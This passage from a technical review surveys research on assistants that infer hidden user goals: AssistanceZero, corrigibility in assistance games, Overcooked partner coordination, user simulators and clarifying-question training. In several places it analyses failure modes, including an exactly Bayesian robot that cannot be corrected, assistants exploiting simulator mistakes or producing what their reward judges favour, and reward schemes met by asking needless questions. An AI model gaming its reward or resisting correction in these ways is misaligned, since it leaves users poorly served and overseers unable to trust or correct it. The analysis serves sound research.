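Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the human's work without leaving more of the house unfinished. The best assistants were trained with piKL models and the worst with the efficient builders. The researchers used the piKL model based on all the data for the remaining experiments.

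They also trained two assistants by imitation. One learned to predict the human's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the goal removed. The other started from that network and learned to copy the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings. Paired with the chosen human model, these assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26.0%. The second imitator had only nine recorded episodes to copy, which put it at a disadvantage.

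Sixteen people then each built a house five times. The first was for practice, and they did the other four alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. The researchers did not tell them which assistant was which. Participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals between ±0.3 and ±0.5. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

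They were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had built walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the others. An accurate belief about the house would produce this behavior, and so would a rule such as "when the human breaks one of my blocks, break the ones beside it". The resulting behavior would differ if someone broke a block in a finished wall just to climb through. An assistant with an accurate belief would leave the rest of the wall standing, while one following the rule would break the neighboring blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this case.

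### Where the belief came from

AssistanceZero has something like a belief, but the assistance reward did not produce it. The program has access to θ during training and uses it as the correct answer for the goal prediction. The term −log p(θ | h) is the loss from the coin example, so its average is lowest when the prediction agrees with Bayes' rule. A developer could train the same prediction on recorded play without giving the assistant any reward. The experiment therefore shows that an engineered belief can make a large assistance game manageable, but not whether a network would form one from reward alone.

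The prediction is also simpler than a full belief, which would assign a probability to each of 10^400 houses. It consists of 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each of 1,100 locations. If the walls are equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the prediction assigns 50% to each material at every wall location and doesn't capture the fact that the walls must match. These separate probabilities are still enough to score the next block, because the reward counts blocks one at a time. And once the human places a wooden block, the network can raise the probability of wood at every wall location, because it recomputes the whole prediction from the longer history.

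Although the network was trained directly on the right answer, its predictions tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Such an assistant would be too sure that a new user wanted the previous user's house, and would defer too little. The penalty for moving away from earlier predictions was meant to correct this overfitting. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with the penalty and 18.1% without it, but each figure has a margin of about five percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

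When AssistanceZero searches, its choices depend on its goal prediction, because the search uses predicted goals to estimate rewards. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and chose actions from the policy output alone, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. The policy and the goal prediction are parallel outputs of the same inner layers, and neither is an input to the other. The policy may use the information that drives the prediction, or it may have learned direct responses to common situations by copying the search. The paper's results fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require tests on the shared layers.

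Adding a goal-prediction output to the best PPO assistant reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%. Training a network to predict the goal evidently does not ensure that its policy makes good use of what it has learned.

The effect of removing memory is another clue, though an ambiguous one. Without its recurrent layers, AssistanceZero built −0.6% of the house, so its net contribution was slightly negative. It could still see every block in place and who last changed each location, which is much of the evidence about the goal. From three stone walls of the same height, for instance, an assistant can infer a lot about the fourth. The result suggests that the full network gained something from its memory, perhaps the order in which the human worked or where the human hesitated. But removing the recurrent layers also reduced the network from eight layers to six, so the loss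 of memory may not explain the whole drop in performance.

Researchers could use the existing network to test more directly whether the assistant defers because it is uncertain. At each location, they could compare the probability the network assigns to a block with how readily the assistant places it. They could also present the same arrangement of blocks after two histories that, under Bayes' rule, support different houses. An assistant that only completes familiar patterns would act the same way after both.

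The game itself demands little caution. A wrong block costs 1, but removing it earns 1 back. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a point earned ten steps later is worth about 0.6, so a mistake corrected after ten steps costs only 0.4. For a block that nobody else would place, guessing then pays whenever

p − 0.4 × (1 − p) > 0,

which is true for any p above about 0.29. The assistant also has no way to ask a question. Its deference can only take the form of waiting, watching and accepting corrections, and the reward for waiting is small when it can undo its mistakes so cheaply.

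### An exact belief that prevents correction

If supervised training had given AssistanceZero a perfect belief, the assistant could still have been hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates this with a robot that updates its belief exactly by Bayes' rule and involves no trained network. A person and the robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1:

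| Person's block, then robot's | Goal: both at the side | Goal: one at the side, one on top |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants both blocks at the side will always start there, while someone who wants one of each is equally likely to start in either place. If the robot begins with a belief of b in the first goal and the person places a block at the side, its new belief is

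b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.3, this is only 0.46. The robot concludes that the person probably wants one of each and puts its block on top, which spoils the shape. The person can't prevent this by starting on top, because the robot would then be certain that the goal was one of each. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants both blocks at the side has no way to get that result. Although the robot is uncertain, calculates correctly and watches the person, it can't be corrected, because its model of the person leaves out the possibility that people choose actions to inform it.

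The paper's solution is a robot that expects such teaching. A person who wants one block on top and one at the side does best to place the top block first, since the robot will then reliably add the side block. So when the person starts at the side, the robot can infer that both blocks belong there. As the person approaches perfect rationality, the robot's belief in that goal approaches 1, whatever its initial belief.

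The paper proves that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for "action-separable" games, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. In these games, each goal has best human actions that no other goal shares, and the human loses no reward by choosing them. Real people may not choose these actions. Someone who wants one of each might casually start at the side, which would be a good move for a person building alone. The teaching-aware robot would then add a second block at the side and earn 0, where the simpler robot with b = 0.3 would have earned 2. The paper argues that expecting teaching is still worthwhile because it makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

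The same example shows that a high reward can be weak evidence of a belief. The teaching-aware robot puts its block at the side whether the person starts at the side or on top. A network that always placed its block at the side, regardless of the person's move, would get the maximum reward with this partner, so gradient descent would not push it to form a belief.

### Learning from reward without a belief

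Ananthakrishnan and colleagues go further and prove guarantees for an assistant that stores no belief about θ. In their repeated game, θ may change from round to round. Each round, the human sees θ and takes one action, the assistant responds with one action, and both observe the reward. The assistant in effect learns a table of responses to human actions. It runs a separate learning procedure for each possible human action to track which responses have earned the most after that action.

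Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but reducing its bound by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code the human can use to announce a new assistant policy, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

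These guarantees require a lot of the human, who must also run a learning algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly computes a good pair of policies from past goals and plays the human's half, changing policies seldom enough for the assistant to adapt. The sequence of goals must also not depend on the players' past actions.

The assistant relies on a table of cues, but it is protected from the failure of the booking program that reacts to tone because it continues to observe the reward. If a human action starts to require a different response, the old response earns less reward and the assistant changes it. A deployed assistant normally does not observe its reward, so it lacks this protection.

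## Tests with human partners the assistant was not trained on

A deployed assistant relies on what it learned from its training partner, usually a simulated human. During training, the assistant is rewarded for any response that works with that partner, including responses to habits that real people do not have. A booking program that asks for missing details at the right moments in training may therefore have learned only to recognize how its simulated customers write when they leave something out.

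### Two reasons to fail with a new partner

An assistant can make the same mistakes with real people either because it updates its belief about their goals using a wrong model of them, or because it has no such belief.

Suppose that half of the simulated customers want each San José. Those going to Costa Rica always write just "San José", while 96% of those going to California add the state. After a message that says only "San José", the correct belief in Costa Rica is

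0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.96.

This is above the asking threshold of 0.95, so the best response is to book Costa Rica without asking. If real customers rarely add the state or the country, the belief should be about 0.5, and the program books the wrong ticket for half of them. A program that has no belief and has only learned to book Costa Rica when given the bare name makes the same mistakes.

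Other evidence can distinguish the two programs. Suppose that in training, customers going to California were 50 times as likely as the others to have a California hotel in their calendars. If a customer with such a hotel writes only "San José", the odds change from 25 to 1 for Costa Rica to 2 to 1 for California. The program with a belief now asks which San José the customer means, while the other still books Costa Rica. Retraining with a more accurate human model would correct the first program, but the second might just learn another shortcut.

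### Self-play in a cooking game

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Unlike in an assistance game, no goal is hidden, because both players know the recipe. But neither knows how the other will do the work.

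In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' illustrations, an agent that prepares for its opponent's best move expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, an agent that counts on its partner to make the best move expects 8 points and gets 1 when its partner errs.

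The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one imitation model on half of the recordings, to serve as a training partner, and another on the other half, to stand in for people in tests. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the test model they struggled even to match the first imitation model's performance. Agents that had trained with the first imitation model did much better.

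Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The self-play agents behaved rigidly. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go around in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

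The advantage of training with a human model was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the test model could not do. Such adaptation could also hide the fact that an assistant is responding to cues. A customer who notices that the booking program asks questions only when she sounds unsure may start adding "maybe" to her messages. The program's score would then improve even though its rule had not changed.

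Another experiment produced a failure similar to one caused by a wrong human model. A planning program chose its moves by calculating ahead with a model of its partner. It did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with the first imitation model and played with the second, although both had learned from the same pool of recordings. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers had made the models deterministic, so the planner allowed for only one next move by its partner in each situation. When the partner did something else, the planner kept using the same model.

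### Training with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that replaces the single training partner with a varied group. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that each could settle on its own habits. They saved every agent at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. The 96 saved partners differed in habits and skill. A new agent then learned a best response to the whole group. The partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

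The booking game shows why variety can restore deference. Suppose that only half of the simulated customers write as before, and the other half never add a state or country. The bare name then comes from every customer going to Costa Rica and from 52% of those going to California, so the belief in Costa Rica is

1 / (1 + 0.52) = 0.66,

and the best response is to ask. An ideal assistant trained with a mixture of people is uncertain about what kind of person it is dealing with as well as what that person wants.

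Strouse and colleagues' agent and a partner that imitated human players delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. When the agent was trained without partly trained and untrained partners, the average was 4.7. The same change in training reduced the average with a partner that acted at random from 8.6 to 1.0. The agent also did better than one trained with an imitation model, even when the test partner was another imitation model. In a study with 114 people, it again scored higher than the alternatives, and people preferred playing with it.

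Training partners with different habits may still all want the same thing. When onion soup is the most efficient dish, *Fictitious Co-Play* agents train only with partners who make onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how such an agent spoils the tomato soup of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. This is the Overcooked case closest to an assistance game, because the agent must infer the person's preference, which its training partners gave it no reason to consider.

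Training with varied partners might help because one of them happens to behave like people, or because the group covers more situations. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined this with 25 human players and CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to have different habits. The ordinary self-play habit worked well in only half of the situations where the right move depends on the partner's habits. The agent also needed to know the other habits, which favors the second explanation.

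### Removing arbitrary habits

Another approach removes the incentive to rely on arbitrary habits. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn its value, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play settle on the same 1-point lever and earn 1 in training. But an agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one. If each of the nine is equally likely, the two agents match 1/9 of the time and earn about 0.11 on average. Two agents that choose the 0.9 lever always match, so they earn 0.9.

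*Other-Play* leads agents to that lever by relabeling the game at random in training. If φ is a relabeling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two 1-point levers, training looks for the pair of policies that maximizes

E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where J is the shared reward and the average runs over all such relabelings. A preference for one particular 1-point lever no longer pays, because the partner's version of that lever keeps changing. Hu and colleagues also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents from separate training runs scored higher together with Other-Play than with self-play, and early results with people pointed the same way.

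The method removes only the habits that the relabeling disturbs. Shuffling the colors in Hanabi prevents agents from giving a color a secret meaning, but according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), they still tend to adopt a convention based on rank, in which a hint about a card's number tells the partner to play it. Reliance on tone in the booking game would also survive, since hesitant customers there do leave out more, and swapping hesitant and firm wording would change the game. A developer could shuffle tone anyway, but this would remove genuine evidence along with the shortcut.

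### Varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it could not rely on habits that suit only one. Jha and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that generates new kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues summarize the result in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), writing that the agent coordinated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, although it had trained only with itself. When Jha and colleagues tried to add varied partners, standard networks did not perform well.

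Zhang and colleagues successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens. They trained a group of partners across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with that group, again across many kitchens. They also trained the agent to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. In a simpler game, two players must meet at one of two places. When both the partner and the places were unfamiliar, an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method earned about half as much as the new agent. Training in varied surroundings had not been enough to keep Jha and colleagues' agent from learning arbitrary habits.

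In Overcooked, 73 people played with six types of agent in two kitchens. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than the others, and people rated it the most adaptable.

### Chat assistants and simulated users

A chat assistant's partner is much harder to simulate than a cook. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the simulator's effect by changing only the simulator. Each simulated user has an intent hidden from the assistant, such as making a text more concise. After up to five exchanges, two language-model judges that can see the intent score the conversation, and their average score is the assistant's reward. The setup is close to an assistance game with the intent as θ, except that the reward comes from the judges instead of the user.

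All the assistants started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model, and all the simulators in the main comparison started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three simulators were simply prompted to play a human user. The first invented the whole conversation, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third also received a persona, such as an impatient user. A fourth simulator was trained to imitate the users in about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT.

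The instructions for the first two told the simulator to be vague early in the conversation and let the assistant ask for clarification. An assistant trained with the first could therefore learn to ask in its opening reply, whether or not the message was vague. Suh and colleagues measured response quality but not whether the assistants asked at the right moments, so their results do not show whether this happened.

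In one study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the first role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
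| Trained with the simulator fitted to real users, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the first role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference in tests with people. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, the resulting assistant did slightly better than the original, beating it 55.4% of the time. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, personas to 61.3%, and the fitted simulator to 68.4%. The fitted simulator's advantage over the first role-playing simulator was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding what the user wants.

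Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants with simulators they had not trained with. The scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, include these:

| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the first role-playing simulator | Trained with the fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
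| Simulator fitted to a separate set of conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Scores are lower with some simulators than with others, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored highest with every simulator, including the role-playing ones it was not trained with. The assistant trained by role-play scored almost as high with its own training partner, but nearly 10 points lower with either fitted simulator. In a comparison using the second role-playing simulator, the gap also widened as conversations with the fitted simulator grew longer.

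With the fitted simulator, the assistant trained by role-play still scored 12 points higher than the original assistant, but people in the study did not notice the improvement. The same judges supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. Changing the simulated user does not test for this unless the judges change too.

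Making the role-playing simulator larger did not significantly improve the resulting assistants. Versions of the third simulator based on newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that beat the original 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% before. Among fitted simulators, the largest produced the best assistant, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% for simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable model plays a more fluent user but not a more typical one, whereas a larger fitted simulator captures more of what real users do.

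Human data helped in this experiment, although Strouse and colleagues got better results without it. The two results are compatible because the imitation model in the cooking game learned from only a few recorded games per kitchen and gave the agent a single partner. A simulator fitted to hundreds of thousands of conversations is both more realistic and more varied than a role-playing model, and this experiment did not test the effects of realism and variety separately.

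Even a fitted simulator is reliable only in conversations like those it learned from. As training changes the assistant, it may lead the simulator into unfamiliar exchanges and learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. They note a drawback that matters for deference, which is that an assistant trained with only one or two simulated turns ahead may never learn to ask questions whose benefits come later.

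### Simulated users that rate the assistant

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had the simulated user also supply the reward. Before each new message, their simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply, consisting of a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5. This can reveal dissatisfaction that a user would not express. To create training examples, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to infer such evaluations from real conversations.

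The ratings agreed better with those of real people than the ratings of prompted simulators did. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34. The gains for the trained assistants were small. The original assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench's checklists. Each kind of training raised this to about 40%:

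| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | The simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fitted to real users, without evaluations | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fitted, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fitted, with evaluations | The simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

The clearer benefit of removing the judge was that it cut computation by more than half. With a separate judge, the ordinary fitted simulator scored less than a point higher than the role-playing one. Suh and colleagues had found a gap of about five points between their fitted simulator and the role-playing one that also began with real messages. The two experiments used different models and reward schemes, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the advantage of fitted simulators may depend heavily on the setup. Naous and colleagues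 evaluated the trained assistants with a language model as judge, not with people.

A reward from the user is closer to the assistance game, but it makes the assistant more dependent on one simulator. An error in that simulator can distort both the user's messages and the reward. The user's ratings also cover only what a user could notice at the time. A customer who hasn't noticed that her ticket is for the wrong San José might rate the booking 5 out of 5, and the assistant would learn that it did not need to ask.

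### What a change of partner can reveal

If an assistant does worse when only its partner changes, but an assistant trained with other partners does not, the first assistant was relying on something specific to its training. This comparison does not show whether that assistant had a belief based on a wrong model of the human or no belief at all, because both booking programs in the earlier example would do badly with customers who never name the state.

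A good result is also ambiguous. A program trained with the mixed group of customers could ask which "San José" a customer means because it weighs the two cities and the two kinds of customer, or because it has learned the rule "ask when the message gives only the name". Either program would do well with both kinds of customer, and adding more simulators might only teach the second program more such rules.

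Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that their adaptable agent keeps track of its partner. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal activity whether the partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. It could not do this for an agent that had trained only with itself and without the prediction task. The adaptable agent also put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but in the pot where that onion would complete a soup when its partner was weak.

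However, the agent's internal activity reflected the partner's general skill, not the details of what the partner was about to do. Skill is also different from a goal, because a clumsy cook and an expert may both want tomato soup. To test whether the agent has a belief about the goal, an experimenter would have to keep the partner's skill and habits the same and change only the evidence about which soup the partner wants.

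## Experiments that train language models to ask questions

Some researchers train language models to ask questions, usually with a simulated user whose intent the model cannot see. In an early example, *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues had a model question simulated users, then fine-tuned it on the conversations that made a good final response more likely. In another, *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu and colleagues rewarded each reply for its effect on simulated later turns. More recent studies take a similar approach and differ mainly in how they score a question. Some of their scoring methods would reward a model that asks in response to cues as highly as one that tracks its uncertainty.

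### Knowing when to stop

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game has the same penalties as the booking game and allows up to three questions, which a scripted user answers truthfully. The assistant sees the original list of candidates throughout, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions, but must itself work out which ones the answers have excluded.

To find out how many questions an episode needs, the researchers wrote an oracle, a program that knows which object the user means. It repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates, until one is left. In one episode, the user asks about a gray jacket and the list contains eight candidates. Asking about the brand leaves five, asking whether the jacket is in the left or right half of the scene leaves two, and asking whether it is in the top or bottom half leaves one, so the episode needs three questions.

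The cue rule "ask if the list has more than one entry" can earn most of the reward because it always gets the first decision right. A model trained to copy the oracle on only 150 episodes learned this decision almost perfectly. The length of the original list does not show when to stop asking, but only 232 of the 2,483 test episodes (about 9%) call for more than one question.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared four ways of training a language model with 7 billion parameters:

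- *Imitation* teaches the model to copy the oracle's decision at every step.
- *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) has the model play each episode four times. It then strengthens everything the model wrote in the attempts that earned more than the group's average, and weakens the rest.
- *ArCHer* trains a second network to estimate the value of asking and of answering at each turn. These estimates decide between the two and also guide the training of the model that writes the text.
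- *BACE* (belief-aware critic with epistemic tracking) freezes the imitation-trained model, which proposes one question and one answer at each turn. Reinforcement learning trains only a "chooser" that picks between them. The chooser also receives a list of the candidates that remain, which ordinary code works out from the conversation.

The last three methods start from the imitation-trained model. In the table, an answer is on time if the assistant asked exactly as many questions as the oracle.

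| Method | Average reward | On time and correct, two questions needed | On time and correct, three questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.479 |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 0.660 | 0.250 |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 0.623 | 0.200 |
| BACE | 0.940 | 0.853 | 0.562 |

The last column covers only 48 episodes, and 15 of those need more than three questions or have no solution. Without training, the model asked in 52% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of those that needed one. It earned 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

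GRPO and ArCHer usually went wrong by answering when they should have asked one more question. In the gray jacket episode, both stopped with two candidates left and picked the wrong one. One of the five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more. This is close to the rule "if the list is long, ask once and then answer". The run still earned 0.881, only 0.057 less than the model it had started from.

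These results leave open whether reward alone can teach a model when to stop. GRPO scores each conversation as a whole, so useful and useless questions in it get equal credit. When all four conversations on a task earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The starting model was already right almost every time, which probably explains why GRPO updated the weights only 38 to 66 times over 11,035 training episodes, while BACE made about 28,000 updates. ArCHer was still improving when its training ended.

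### A belief supplied from outside

In all five training runs, more than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate is left. With these penalties, asking is better than guessing between equally likely candidates, so the rule nearly matches the asking threshold.

The rule and the threshold would differ if one candidate were much more likely than the others. Suppose two jackets remain, but the user is standing beside one, which makes it the right one with probability 0.97. An assistant that weighs the burden of a question against the risk of a mistake would answer, while one that counts candidates would ask. BACE's computed belief cannot represent this case, because it treats all remaining candidates as equally likely.

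The code that computes the belief starts with the full list and deletes every candidate that does not fit an answer. When the researchers checked it in 348,600 game states, it was wrong in fewer than 100. BACE receives the result as a line in its prompt that names the objects still possible, and as a set of numbers, such as the fraction of candidates left, that goes directly to the chooser's final layers.

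Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested the effect of the line in BACE's prompt by training three runs with it and three without it, for 2,000 episodes each. Without the line, the share answered correctly and on time fell from 0.832 to 0.804 in two-question episodes and from 0.514 to 0.361 in three-question episodes, although the three-question results varied widely among the runs without the line. Those runs still had access to a belief, because the chooser continued to receive the numbers.

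A further check shows that the numbers affected the chooser's decisions more than the line in the prompt did. The researchers changed a fully trained chooser's inputs in 690 situations. Deleting the line changed none of its decisions, while recalculating the numbers as if the answers had excluded nothing changed 220. In 218 of those 220 situations, the chooser asked another question even though only one candidate was left.

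BACE therefore shows that reward can teach a network to act on an accurate belief supplied to it. The benefit can be large. An imitation-trained model that had seen fewer multi-question episodes earned 0.908 alone and 0.945 with BACE's chooser. But the experiment doesn't show whether reward would lead a network to build such a belief itself, because code outside the network built the belief. Training a chooser without the line or the numbers would test this more directly, but Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not try it.

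The imitation-trained model is better evidence that a network can keep track of the remaining candidates itself. It never saw a list of them, yet it asked the right number of questions in 89% of two-question episodes. It must have learned to use something in the conversation that indicates when the answers are enough to identify the object. However, it learned this from an oracle that knew the right object and the remaining candidates at every step, which an assistance reward does not provide.

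The researchers also helped BACE learn the value of asking questions. Before reinforcement learning began, they tried both asking and answering at every turn of 150 episodes, so that the chooser could learn the reward for each. A network that has already stopped asking gets no such comparison. Short training runs were still sometimes unstable. In one, the chooser's estimates for asking and answering became almost equal, and the chooser swung between asking in none of the ambiguous situations and asking in most of them.

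### Paying for an ambiguity label

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model of the same size to answer questions about financial reports. One user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has a figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A second language model plays the user, knows which year she means, and has instructions to reveal only what the assistant asks for. The method, called CIGAsk, combines three rewards:

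- a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the wording of the final answer matches the right answer;
- for each question, 0.3 times its *information gain*;
- a bonus or penalty of 0.3 that depends on whether human annotators labeled the query ambiguous.

To calculate the information gain, the program uses a frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training. If y is the right answer, the gain is

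log P(y | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply),

where P is the probability that the frozen copy assigns. Suppose the assistant asks which period the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is then log 4, or about 1.39, and the question earns about 0.42. A vague request for more context, which only makes the user repeat herself, earns next to nothing.

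The bonus depends on the label and on whether the assistant asked anything at all:

| Label | Assistant asks | Assistant does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. Each row below comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Reward | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries | Average answer score |
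|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the label bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Without the information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Answer score only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The version in the bottom row is closest to an assistance reward, because it rewards the model only for giving the user the answer she wanted. It hardly taught the model to ask questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model had never asked a question in the tests, so it may have asked too few during training to learn that asking helped. The label bonus avoids this problem by penalizing the model whenever it fails to ask about an ambiguous query.

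The full version still asks many needless questions. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the top row, ambiguous queries that prompt a question make up about 14% of all queries and clear ones make up about 22%, so most of the queries that the model asks about are clear. The method does not always lead to this. Another model of similar size, trained in the same way, asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

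High rates of asking about ambiguous queries would not show that uncertainty drives the questions. Let P be the probability that annotators labeled a query ambiguous, given the features of the query to which the model responds. The average bonus for asking is

0.3 × P − 0.3 × (1 − P) = 0.3 × (2P − 1),

and the average bonus for not asking is −0.3 × P. Taken alone, the bonus therefore favors asking whenever P is above 1/3. Neither the user's intent nor the model's belief about it appears in this calculation. A model can earn the bonus by noticing that the year is missing, or by noticing a turn of phrase that happened to be common in the queries with that label.

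The bonus can even penalize a program for deferring to the user only when it is uncertain, because the bonus depends on whether annotators saw an ambiguity, which is not always when the program needs help. Suppose annotators label a message ambiguous whenever it says only "San José", and one user who sends such a message has a hotel in Costa Rica in her calendar. A program that acts on its belief about what she wants books the right ticket without asking and loses 0.3, while a program that reacts to the bare name asks and gains 0.3. If annotators labeled another message clear but the first program is unsure what it means, the program loses 0.3 by asking, although a better answer might make up for that loss.

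The information gain does not correct this. If the frozen copy already gives the right answer a probability near 1, a question adds almost nothing to that probability, so the gain is about 0. The gain therefore does not penalize a needless question, and only the label bonus discourages it.

Li and colleagues also tested the model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not seen in training. It asked for clarification on about 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, NQ Open. The examples they give are sensible, such as asking which year a user means by "this month" in a question about the Oscars. But the model may have asked too rarely. Another dataset in the study, AmbigNQ, draws on the same source as NQ Open, and 79% of its questions are labeled ambiguous. If NQ Open has even half that share of ambiguous questions, the model did not ask about most of them.

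For unlabeled data, Li and colleagues suggest estimating a query's ambiguity by having the model answer it several times and measuring how much the answers vary. A bonus based on that estimate would reward the model for asking when it is unsure, which is closer to uncertainty-driven deference. It would still not encourage the model to ask when it is confident in the wrong interpretation.

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for writing its reasoning and a question in the required format. They also rewarded the question's quality, which another language model scored on criteria such as relevance and clarity. They gave no reward for completing the user's task and no penalty for unnecessary questions, so a model could earn the full reward by ending every turn with a well-written question.

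The training still raised the success rate from 25.6% to 46.2% in simulated conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants, and it cut the average length from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The training dialogues all contained ambiguities that called for a question, and the test conversations came from the same source, so a general habit of asking questions may have been enough to produce these gains. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that in other settings the reward could encourage long or repetitive questions.

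### Better questions without practice in stopping

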